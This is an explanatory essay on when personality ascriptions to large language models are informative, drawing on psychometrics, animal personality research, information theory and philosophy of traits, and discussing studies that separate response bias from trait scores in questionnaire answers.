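# What would make personality ascriptions to language models informative

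## Personality traits, language models and the limits of stability

A personality ascription is a statement that a system has a trait, for example that a person is shy, a dog is aggressive or a chatbot is cautious. In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and it varies between individuals. People now make such statements about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give the models questionnaires from human psychology and report the scores as profiles, and developers publish descriptions of the character they want a model to have. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that the profiles matter in practice because they affect how people judge a model's safety and whether researchers can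 use models as stand-ins for human participants.

The first evidence for a trait is usually stability, meaning that a test gives the same result when repeated, but a stable result can be uninformative. Suppose a questionnaire asks for agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with "I worry about things" and later with "I keep my cool", and a model answers 4 to both and to every other item, every time it takes the test. Its answers are perfectly stable, but they don't show whether its output tends towards worry or calm. Meyer and colleagues found five such models among the 56 they tested.

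### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document in the voice of almost any kind of writer. In post-training, developers narrow this range by training the model further on example conversations and on judgments of its replies, so that by default it responds as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Outside researchers also use it to change the behaviour of a finished model.

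In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the text the model receives changes from one conversation to the next. That text often includes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's first message. A system prompt may ask for a persona, a character that the model's output expresses; the default assistant is also a persona. Because one set of weights can produce many personas, a sentence like "this model is agreeable" is incomplete until the speaker specifies whether the trait belongs to the weights, the default assistant, a prompted role or a single conversation.

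One more setting matters for stability. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a number *T*, the sampling temperature:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If the answer "4" has a score of 2, "3" has a score of 1, and anything else has a negligible chance, the model answers 4 in about 73% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 88% at 0.5. At zero the formula does not apply, and the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

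### How psychologists measure traits

The Big Five, the most widely used description of human personality, has five broad dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotion). Psychologists usually measure them by self-report. Respondents rate statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party", and psychologists combine the ratings for each dimension into a score.

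Researchers have applied this procedure to language models with little change. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one of 300 items and one of 44. For each item, they ranked the permitted answers by the probability the model assigned to them, rather than asking the model to write an answer. They presented each item separately so that earlier items could not influence later ones.

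Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, for instance between a first and a second sitting, or among items meant to measure the same thing. Validity is whether the test measures what its makers say it does. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. Serapio-García and colleagues point out that a model's answers about agreeableness might be perfectly consistent without reflecting any tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

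Researchers commonly express both properties with the correlation coefficient *r*, which is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to +1. If twenty models take a questionnaire twice and *r* between the two sets of scores is close to +1, the models that scored high the first time also scored high the second time. An *r* near 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second, at least with a straight-line forecast. If one set of numbers never varies, its standard deviation is zero and *r* is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. *r* is therefore undefined for the model that always answers 4, whatever its answers are compared with.

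### Personality in octopuses, crickets and fish

Researchers ascribed personalities to animals before they ascribed them to language models. Kaiser and Müller's *What Is an Animal Personality?* reports that this began in the late 1930s, and that the idea that insects might have personalities long met with scepticism and even ridicule. Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so biologists had to study their behaviour.

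In an influential early study, *Personalities of Octopuses (Octopus rubescens)*, Mather and Anderson (1993) tested 44 small red octopuses in three situations. The experimenters opened the lid of the tank, touched the animal with a test-tube brush, and offered it a live crab, as Mather later described in *To boldly go where no mollusc has gone before*. They recorded nineteen common responses and used a statistical analysis to reduce these to three dimensions, which they labelled activity, reactivity and avoidance. An individual's position on the dimensions was stable over time. Together, the three dimensions accounted for less than half (45%) of the variation.

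Later biologists mostly worked with a thinner notion. On this view animals have personalities when individuals of one species differ in their behaviour and the differences persist. Authors disagree about how much persistence they want. Kaiser and Müller note that some definitions demand stability over time and consistency across contexts, while others accept either one, and the "and/or" survives in recent work such as *Stability of short-term boldness personality under nutritional and disturbance stress*, on a social spider. (Some biologists also study whole groups of correlated behaviours under the name of behavioural syndromes.)

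The standard measure for the thin notion is repeatability, *R*. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* gives the usual formula:

*R* = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

The first variance measures how much the individuals' averages differ, and the second measures how much a single individual varies around its own average. *R* is 1 if each animal always behaves the same way but the animals differ from one another, and 0 if they all vary around the same average.

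*Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) reports how far 238 crickets walked in an open arena in 220 seconds, with each cricket tested up to three times. Some crickets came from an ordinary outbred population and the rest from five inbred lines, each made up of almost genetically identical crickets. For the outbred crickets, the variance between individuals was 2.3 and the variance within individuals was 3.4 (in units of 10,000 square centimetres), which gives *R* = 2.3 / 5.7, or about 0.40. For the inbred crickets, the variances were 0.81 and 4.6, which gives *R* = 0.81 / 5.41, or 0.15.

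The outbred figure is typical. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Bell and colleagues pooled 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species and found an average repeatability of 0.37, meaning that differences between individuals accounted for a little more than a third of the variation in behaviour. Individual studies range widely around this average. *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* reports a repeatability of 0.56 for the time each of 24 zebrafish spent in the middle of its tank, measured over six trials.

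*R* is a property of a population on a particular test, not of an individual cricket. It can change when the other animals in the sample change, even if a given cricket behaves exactly as before.

### Do thermostats have personalities?

The formula for *R* also applies to objects. If each thermostat in a set has a constant error, the errors have a variance of 1 square degree across the set, and repeated readings of one thermostat have a variance of 0.01, then *R* = 1 / 1.01, or 0.99, far above the average for animals. Loaded dice can also have a high *R* if each is thrown many times. If the long-run averages of the dice in a bag have a variance of 0.25, and single throws of one die have a variance of 2.9, about the same as for a fair die, then *R* for single throws is only 0.08. For averages of a hundred throws, the variance within a die falls to 0.029 and *R* rises to 0.90. The triviality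 objection is that if personality is only repeatable individual differences, the thermostats and the dice have it.

Biologists have made much the same complaint about their own field. In *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights* (2017), Beekman and Jordan observed that honeybee queens and workers differ consistently over time and between contexts, and that it would be absurd to explain this by their personalities when the cause is how the colony fed them as larvae. They also objected to renaming a measured speed or distance "boldness", which they argued makes it more attractive to the public without adding to anyone's understanding. Their most damaging point is that if any correlation, however small, counts as personality, then no data could ever show that a species lacks it.

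The thermostats have a real counterpart in small mass-produced robots. In *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023) ran the same drive-straight program on a group of them. Each robot veered to one side by its own amount, which varied less from run to run than it did across the group. In a light-seeking task where the rule was to turn right whenever the reading got worse, robots that veered left did worse than the others, and some with a strong leftward bias drove out of the area. So a measurement from one task helped to explain performance in another, which the constant answer of 4 cannot do. But calling the bias a personality would add nothing useful to "it veers left".

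The reply is that a minimal definition is a good starting point for research, as long as nobody treats it as the end point. It requires no prior view about which creatures have minds, and it lets biologists compare an octopus with a cricket using the same quantity. It is also less empty than Beekman and Jordan suggest, since a test for repeatability can come out negative. In three of the five inbred lines that Sweep and colleagues studied, the variance between individuals was close to zero. Researchers also sometimes decline to use the word "personality" after a positive result. *Sex-specific but not urbanisation-related behavioural differences in a wolf spider, Pardosa alacris* reports repeatable scores for activity and boldness but does not claim to have tested personality in the strict sense. The retest followed soon after the first trial, so hunger or stress might have carried over.

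This reply seems right as far as it goes, but making it means conceding the main point, that the thermostat passes if repeatability is the only test. Repeatability also doesn't show what causes the consistency. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, distinguishes researchers who use *R* only to describe a dataset from those who want it to isolate lasting differences within the individuals, and finds neither reading incorrect. The second reading requires more evidence than *R* itself.

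### Why stability is cheap in software

A repeatability of 0.37 is informative for an animal because it shows that individuals differ consistently even though hunger, age, ambient temperature and recent experience alter their behaviour between tests. A language model's weights do not change between tests, and each test can begin with an empty conversation, so the model has no such history unless someone supplies it. At a sampling temperature of zero, the same prompt also gives the same answer, apart from occasional differences caused by hardware rounding, so a hundred repetitions amount to a single observation.

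The experimenter can even choose the value of *R* by changing the temperature. Suppose the earlier model, which scores "4" one point above "3", is joined by a second with the reverse preference. At a temperature of 1, their average answers are 3.73 and 3.27, the variance between them is 0.053, the variance within each is 0.197, and *R* is 0.21. *R* rises to 0.58 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1 at zero. Changing the temperature leaves both models' weights the same, so whatever character they have cannot have become more pronounced.

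Perfect stability can also occur without individual differences. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies find that models share a profile, high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If a group of models all gave identical answers on every occasion, both variances would be zero and *R* would be undefined.

Reliability statistics need answers that differ, and Serapio-García and colleagues had too little variation, so they created it by changing the prompts. They combined fifty short self-descriptions (one mentions a liking for remodelling homes) with different wordings of the instructions, which gave 1,250 versions of each test for every model. This is a sensible solution, but it changes what the statistics describe. The "individuals" in the analysis are 1,250 prompted variants of one model. High reliability means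 that each variant tends to answer related questions consistently, which does not show that the default assistant has a trait.

Deployed systems may be less stable than one would expect from fixed weights, because services often run at temperatures above zero and a company may replace the model or edit the system prompt without changing the product's name. Zierahn and colleagues describe the evidence on stability over time as inconclusive: some repeated tests gave similar scores, another study found only limited stability, and researchers have often not reported the correlation between first and second sittings. Such instability would count against an ascription, but stability is only weak evidence for one because fixed weights and a low temperature already explain it. The further conditions that might make an ascription informative are that the answers do not come from a habit of answering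 in a certain way, that behaviour is consistent across prompts and situations, that different behaviours vary together, that the trait predicts behaviour nobody has yet tested, and that researchers can identify a mechanism for it inside the model.

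## What makes an ascription informative, and what theories of traits require

An ascription is informative if knowing the trait improves predictions of behaviour that was not used to assign it, beyond what more easily obtained facts allow. For a language model, those facts include its size, its release date and how the average model behaves. If every small model gives in when a user pushes back and no large model does, calling a particular small model "yielding" adds nothing for someone who knows its size.

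Information theory has a quantity that fits this definition, the conditional mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *B* | *C*) = Σ *p*(*t*, *b*, *c*) log₂ [ *p*(*b* | *t*, *c*) / *p*(*b* | *c*) ]

*T* is the trait label, *B* is the behaviour in a new case, and *C* is the set of more easily obtained facts. Lowercase letters are particular values of each. The probability *p*(*b* | *c*) is the best forecast for someone who knows only those facts, and *p*(*b* | *t*, *c*) is the best forecast for someone who also knows the label. The sum covers all combinations of label, behaviour and facts, each weighted by how often it occurs, *p*(*t*, *b*, *c*). The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The result is zero if the label never changes the forecast.

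### A label worth 0.12 bits

Suppose an evaluator labels half of a group of models "yielding" and the other half "firm". In new conversations the yielding models give in to pushback 70% of the time and the firm ones 30% of the time. Without the label, the chance that a model gives in is 50%. For the two combinations in which a model behaves as its label suggests, the ratio in the formula is 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, and for the two in which it doesn't, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The first pair makes up 70% of cases and the second 30%, so

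*I* = 0.7 × log₂ 1.4 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.12 bits

for each new case, out of a possible 1. That sounds like very little, but it raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 70%.

Psychologists more often report correlations. In this example the correlation between label and behaviour is 0.4, so the label explains 16% of the variance in behaviour (0.4 squared). If the correlation were 0.3, the label would explain 9%. With the same two equal groups, yielding models would then give in 65% of the time and firm ones 35%, and the label would provide about 0.07 bits of information about behaviour.

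Facts that are easier to learn about a model, such as its size, can already provide some or all of the information in a trait label. If all the yielding models are small and all the firm ones are large, the label adds nothing for someone who knows the sizes. If four in five small models are yielding and four in five large ones are firm, and size has no other effect on giving in, the label still adds about 0.08 bits. Knowing which pretrained model a model was built on can also make the label less informative. When Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) wrote *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on a very small number of pretrained models. A trait label in such a collection may do little more than identify which pretrained model was used.

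The choice of *B* matters just as much. The label "reads one degree high" on a thermostat is very informative if *B* is the thermostat's next reading, but uninformative otherwise. So a thermostat's label can still count as informative under the definition, but the speaker has to say what it is supposed to predict. For a trait in the usual sense, *B* has to include more than another run of the same test.

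A small sample can also make an uninformative label look informative. With 20 models and one new case from each, the formula applied to the raw counts gives such a label about 0.04 bits on average by chance alone, a third of the value of the good label above.

### Traits as summaries of acts

Theories of traits differ over what else an ascription needs. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, require the least. On their view, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts, compared with some norm, over a period of observation. To find out which acts count as dominant, they asked undergraduates to think of the three most dominant men or women they knew and write down five things those people had done that showed their dominance. They edited the answers into a list of 100 acts, and judges rated how good an example of dominance each one was. Forbidding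 someone to leave the room came in the top quarter, and walking ahead of everybody else in the bottom quarter. Buss and Craik did the same for five other traits, including agreeableness and aloofness.

A trait in this sense explains nothing. "She issued the command because she is dominant" only groups the command with her other dominant acts. The trait does support forecasts, just as an insurer can expect more accidents from a driver who has had many. The account therefore requires many observed acts, spread over time, and a norm to compare them with. It requires no mechanism, and since the score is a tally, the different kinds of dominant act need not be correlated.

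Vollmer (1993), in *A theory of traits*, criticised the approach for not explaining behaviour. For language models, overlap between the categories may be a more practical difficulty. Angleitner and Demtröder (1988), in *Acts and dispositions*, repeated the work in German and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. A chatbot's praise for a weak poem could count as agreeableness or as flattery, and counting acts can't determine which. Buss and Craik's judges also agreed least on agreeableness, where the average correlation between two judges' ratings was 0.12, compared with 0.44 for quarrelsomeness.

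### Traits as dispositions

A summary covers only what has already happened. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), analysed dispositions through statements about what would happen: a brittle glass is one that would shatter if something struck it, and it is brittle even if nothing ever does. In the same way, a model could be yielding although no user has yet pushed back. What the account requires is a statement of the conditions under which the trait shows itself, and evidence from those conditions. (Psychologists have since described people by if-then profiles and by whole distributions of momentary behaviour, both of which build on the idea that traits show themselves differently in different situations.)

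Later philosophers disagreed about whether a disposition is also a cause. Buss and Craik report that David Armstrong identified brittleness with the molecular bonding that makes glass shatter, while Brian O'Shaughnessy held that a disposition has no causal role. On Armstrong's view, ascribing a trait to a model refers to something inside it, whether or not anyone has found it.

Kaiser and Müller apply the dispositional account to animals and turn it into a definition. An individual animal has a particular personality trait if and only if:

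1. it belongs to a population whose members have different scores on behaviours that indicate the trait;
2. for most of those behaviours, the scores correlate when researchers measure them at least twice;
3. the scores on the different behaviours correlate with one another, and the animal shows at least two of the behaviours in different contexts.

Mustard leaf beetles meet the last condition, since those that approach a new object quickly also start moving sooner after playing dead and spend more time in the open part of an arena. Many studies do not meet this condition. Kaiser and Müller found that, of 30 papers on boldness, some measured only one behaviour, and a surprisingly large number gave no reason for thinking that the behaviour indicated boldness. They recommend deciding first what the trait is. In their view, an animal can show boldness only under an actual or potential threat,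 so exploring a safe place does not count.

The constantly wrong thermostat fails this definition because it has only one behaviour. The left-veering robots of the previous section come uncomfortably close to meeting it, since their bias shows up both when they drive straight and when they look for light. A language model with fixed weights meets the condition about repeated measurement almost automatically, so whether it has a trait depends mostly on the other two conditions. But none of the three sets a minimum size for the correlations, so a trait can satisfy the definition and still carry almost no information, measured in bits.

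### Traits as hidden common causes

Most statistical work on personality assumes something stronger. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from its effects. Sühr and colleagues write the usual model, in its simplest linear form, as

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

where *X*ᵢ is the answer to question *i*, *ξ* is the respondent's position on the trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, *α*ᵢ is a constant and *ε*ᵢ is noise. Factor analysis is a family of methods for estimating such models from correlations.

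The model has a testable consequence called local independence, meaning that answers are unrelated among respondents with the same position on the trait. Suppose the yielding models above give in 70% of the time on questions of fact and 70% of the time on requests to break a rule, the firm ones give in 30% of the time on each, and the two behaviours are independent within each group. Across the whole collection, models give in on both 29% of the time, compared with 25% if the behaviours were unrelated. The hidden difference between the groups produces the whole association, which is weak. Each behaviour has a correlation of 0.4 with the group label, but the two behaviours have a correlation of only 0.16 with each other.

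Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), argue that this way of working makes sense only if the latent variable exists. They contrast dominance with socioeconomic status. Researchers compute socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a rise in salary changes the status, not the other way round. But researchers assume that being dominant causes people to agree with "I would make a good military leader". The paper also argues that a test can wrongly rank John above Jane on a trait only if there is a true order. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom and colleagues argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results.

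A good statistical fit does not prove that a latent variable exists. In an example from Wood (1978), people toss coins, and when researchers treat the tosses as answers to test questions, the results fit a standard test model perfectly. The causal claim that the standard model supports is about differences between people. Researchers can use it to conclude that Einstein scored higher than John because he was more intelligent, but not that intelligence was a force at work inside Einstein when he answered. With height, platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man, so a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people, but nobody has shown that this is true of intelligence.

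The philosopher Naftali Weinberger later objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that Weinberger had clearly spelled out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. The question is easier to investigate for language models than it was for Einstein, because experimenters can alter a model's internal activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

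### Traits as networks

Correlated behaviours need not have a common cause, because they may cause each other. In 2012 the psychologist Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed that personality traits are networks of this kind. Someone who likes people goes to more parties, meets more people there and comes to like parties more, without extraversion having to be a separate cause of each. In the debate over the proposal, Wilt et al. (2012) quote a comparison with a flock, which emerges from the synchronised behaviour of its birds. They agree that psychologists should not treat statistical factors as things, but point out that a causal theory of traits can rest on biology instead. Several theories trace the main dimensions of personality to differences in the nervous system.

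A network account also requires behaviours to influence each other directly, so changing one behaviour should change the behaviours connected to it. This can happen within a conversation with a language model, because the model computes each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. An early apology, for example, can make another apology more likely. Separate conversations can't influence each other this way, so a network account fits a single conversation better than it fits a set of weights. If a model yields in a thousand unconnected conversations, a common source in the weights or the system prompt is the more natural explanation.

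### Traits as patterns that pay their way

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a different standard, originally for beliefs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with some random errors, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. On his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list.

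The yielding models pass this test. Listing whether one of them gave in on each of 100 cases takes 100 bits. Giving the label and then encoding the exceptions efficiently takes about 89, including one for the label. Dennett also puts the point in terms of money, remarking that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them. The connection between betting and the formula is exact. If a bookmaker offers even odds on each case, a bettor who knows the labels and always stakes 40% of her funds on the likelier outcome will increase her funds by about 8.6% per bet in the long run, and log₂ 1.086 is about 0.12.

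This standard allows a lot of error and rival descriptions. Two bettors may use different patterns for the same person, disagree about what she will do on some important occasion, and both make money over the years. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Applied to traits, this means that one evaluator could call a model "agreeable" and another "risk-averse", their forecasts could differ in some cases, and neither need be wrong, which Borsboom and colleagues could not accept.

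A clever enough interpreter might be able to find a pattern in anything. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute the interpretation. If an evaluator needs forty pages of special rules to count a model's replies as "cautious", most of the pattern is in the rules rather than the replies.

### Is successful prediction enough?

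Borsboom and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophers, argue for requiring a real inner cause because someone who treats a latent variable as a mere tool for prediction can't explain why the tool works. Dennett's answer is that many small details can produce an orderly pattern without a single orderly process behind them. He illustrates this with two sets of pictures. He made one by printing clean bars and adding noise, and the other by scattering dots around five centres and then repeatedly recolouring small windows to match the majority colour in each. Both sets show bars, and someone who only wants to describe the dots can reasonably use "bars" for both.

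A label that predicts behaviour for unknown reasons may stop predicting it when conditions change. Suppose an evaluator labels models "yielding" because they apologise a lot, and the label predicts giving in because the same training produced both habits. If a developer then trains the models to stop apologising, they will lose the label but may still give in as often. The value of *I*(*T*; *B* | *C*) is specific to a particular population and set of conditions, and it doesn't show how well the label will predict behaviour elsewhere.

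The two camps are closer than they seem. Dennett argues in a footnote that finding a predictive pattern is already finding a causal power, because changing the pattern changes what happens next. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and whose meaning predicts the crowd better than its typeface does. The barometer example suggests that his claim is too strong. Borsboom and colleagues treat traits as causes only at the level of differences between individuals. Neither side says that a trait must be a single component inside the individual. Dennett attributes a view of that kind, about beliefs, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who expected to find the same pattern, with less noise, in the structures of the brain.

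Predicting a model's behavior seems to be enough to make an ascription informative in settings where someone has measured the accuracy of its predictions. The cause of the behavior matters when people want to apply the ascription elsewhere, such as after an update or on an untried kind of task, because they can tell from the cause which changes will break the prediction.

### Construct validity

Most psychologists have taken a middle course, construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that a theory postulates and no single test defines. Cronbach and Meehl proposed to place each construct in a nomological network, a set of lawlike connections with other attributes and with observable behaviour. If a questionnaire measures negative emotion, for instance, people with a diagnosis of depression should score high on it. Researchers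 must make several different predictions that could fail, but they need not find the attribute in the brain.

Sühr and colleagues add Meehl's later requirement that a good test should put the theory in "grave danger". A prediction's success strongly supports a theory only if it would be a strange coincidence were the theory false. They imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. This is weak support, since larger models with more training data might do better on all the benchmarks. In the notation above, the makers have shown that *I*(*T*; *B*) is above zero but have not accounted for *C*.

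Borsboom and colleagues think that researchers in the tradition that grew from this idea should study whether the attribute exists and what it causes, rather than meaning and correlation. Their standard is simpler to state, but it gives little guidance to someone who has a new kind of system and doesn't yet know which attributes it has. The network is more useful to that person because they can use it to decide what to test next.

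### Two objections to human tests

Zierahn and colleagues recently used published results from Big Five questionnaires to check language models against six characteristics that many psychological frameworks use to define personality traits. They found that the models fully meet none of the six.

| Characteristic | What Zierahn and colleagues report for language models |
|---|---|
| Internal factors | Several studies find consistent answers within a test, but answers vary considerably between test formats |
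| Stability over time | Too little evidence, and it conflicts |
| Consistency over situations | Very little; scores shift with the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner |
| Differences between individuals | Limited; most models share a socially desirable profile |
| Relevance to behaviour | Mixed; prompted personalities affect essays and risk-taking, but self-reports do not consistently predict honesty or flattery |
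| Useful summary of behaviour | Poor; items such as "I leave my belongings around" do not apply, and models often refuse to answer |

The verdict is fair for the claim that these questionnaires measure in models what they measure in people, but it is less damaging to trait ascriptions in general. "Fully" is a high standard, and animals, with an average repeatability of 0.37, would not meet it either. None of the five accounts above requires all six characteristics. Buss and Craik, for example, would drop the requirement for internal factors. Zierahn and colleagues also allow that models may have other stable traits that meet all six, and they suggest strictness in following instructions as a candidate.

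Sühr and colleagues object more fundamentally that it is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is there to be measured, to read a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, but the arm has no pulse. Psychologists calibrated the tests on people, and the scores are meaningful only because of how people's answers correlate with one another.

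The condition they want researchers to check is measurement invariance. A test *X* of a trait *ξ* is invariant for a group *g* if

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

where *F* is the distribution of answers. In words, respondents with the same amount of the trait should be equally likely to give each answer, whether or not they belong to the group. If this fails when the group is language models, then either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, supposing they have it. Similar average scores do not help. On one Big Five test with answers from 1 to 5, human averages run from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness, and answers picked at random average 3.

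A functionalist, who defines psychological terms by what a state does rather than what it is made of, has a reply to the robot arm example. "Pulse" refers to the beating of blood in an artery, so an arm without blood can't have one. "Brittle", by contrast, applies literally to both glass and toffee, although their molecules have little in common, because both shatter when struck. If "yielding" means tending to give in under pressure, then a model with that tendency is yielding in the same sense as a person is. On this view, the ontological error is a much greater danger for traits defined partly by a feeling, as anxiety is, than for traits that consist of ways of acting.

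The reply works, but it gives up the inferences that people usually want to draw from trait words. People who hear that a colleague is agreeable expect her to be trusting, to avoid quarrels and to help when asked, because these tend to go together in humans. A functionalist who calls a model agreeable because it shows one of these behaviours is not justified in expecting the others until someone has tested whether they also go together in models. Sühr and colleagues have a strong case here, because a strong claim about a trait with a familiar human name has to fit the connections that psychologists have established for humans. A narrower word such as "yielding" implies fewer behaviours, and an evaluator can check most of them.

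## Telling a trait from a habit of answering

Some language models tend to pick a particular label or list position even when the options have no meaning. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four options labelled ZK, MP, RV and QT. They told the models that the labels meant nothing, and changed the order of the list from one request to the next. One version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position in the list. Grok 3 picked the first option 50 times out of 50.

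Psychologists call a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one option label, regardless of the question's content, a response bias. Language models have stable response biases, which differ between models. Grok 3's bias, for example, would have made it look like a committed gambler if the options had been to gamble or to keep the money, with the gamble always listed first.

People have response biases too, the best known being acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement in a survey. Retesting does not expose it, because the habit can last as long as a trait does. *The stability of extreme response style and acquiescence over 8 years* reports that lasting differences between respondents explained 49% to 59% of the variance in these two response styles. Psychologists have argued about acquiescence for decades, and *A new model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) mentions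 a 1965 paper that dismissed it as a "myth".

### Items that pull in opposite directions

Psychologists separate traits from response biases by writing items in both directions. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more of the trait (a forward-keyed item), and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less (a reverse-keyed item). A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to pick high ratings agrees with both. Gambling tasks can use the same method. If the risky option is A in some problems and B in others, a risk-taker switches letters, while a respondent biased toward B keeps choosing B.

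Meyer and colleagues express this as a model of a single answer:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's position on the trait, *b* is the response bias and *ε* is noise. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, and it affects only the trait. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves a forward mean *F* and a reverse mean *R*:

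*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Half the difference between the means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a model's answers on a 1–5 scale average 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, close to neutral, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0, a strong tendency to choose high numbers. The model would score 4.2 and look very neurotic on a questionnaire with only the forward items, but score 2.2 and look calm on one with only the reverse items, where answers are subtracted from 6. The model that answers 4 to everything has a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of 1.

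The same reasoning shows what drives the differences within a group. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means. If they differ only in bias, those with higher forward means have higher reverse means as well. When both vary, the covariance of the two means is

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Cov(*θ* + *b*, −*θ* + *b*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

The cross-terms between *θ* and *b* cancel, so the sign is right even if trait and bias are related. If they are unrelated and the noise is negligible, *F* and *R* each have a variance of Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*), and the correlation between them is

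*r* = [Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)] / [Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*)]

The correlation *r* is negative when the trait varies more than the bias and positive when the bias varies more. Rearranging gives the bias's share of the variation between respondents, (1 + *r*) / 2.

### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They tested 56 models, of which 46 can be downloaded by anyone and have 1 to 70 billion weights. The other ten are proprietary models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. Each model answered every item in a new conversation at temperature zero. The researchers compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people.

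The correlation between mean answers to forward and reverse items was negative in people for all five traits, from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism, but positive in models, from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. For neuroticism, the models' correlation was +0.68, so the bias share was (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84%, compared with 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of that between people.

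Two checks support the result. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74. The correlations also hardly changed when the researchers used only reverse items without negation. They checked this because language models handle negation unreliably, and a model that missed the "not" in a reverse item would look biased when it had only misread the question.

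Among the 46 downloadable models, larger ones had slightly smaller biases, but the correlations with size (−0.14 to −0.25) were weak enough to be due to chance. *RBCorr (2026)* reports that larger versions of a model usually spread their choices more evenly over the answer labels than smaller ones. Both findings can be true because differences between model families can hide a trend within each family. The proprietary models had smaller biases than the downloadable ones. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as large on openness and extraversion, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

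The 81–90% describes differences between models, not the share of any one model's score that is bias. If developers trained every model to be equally calm, the trait would not vary, and even a tiny bias would account for 100% of the differences. That is not what happened here, because many of the biases were large and most trait estimates lay near the middle of the scale.

### How to manufacture a profile

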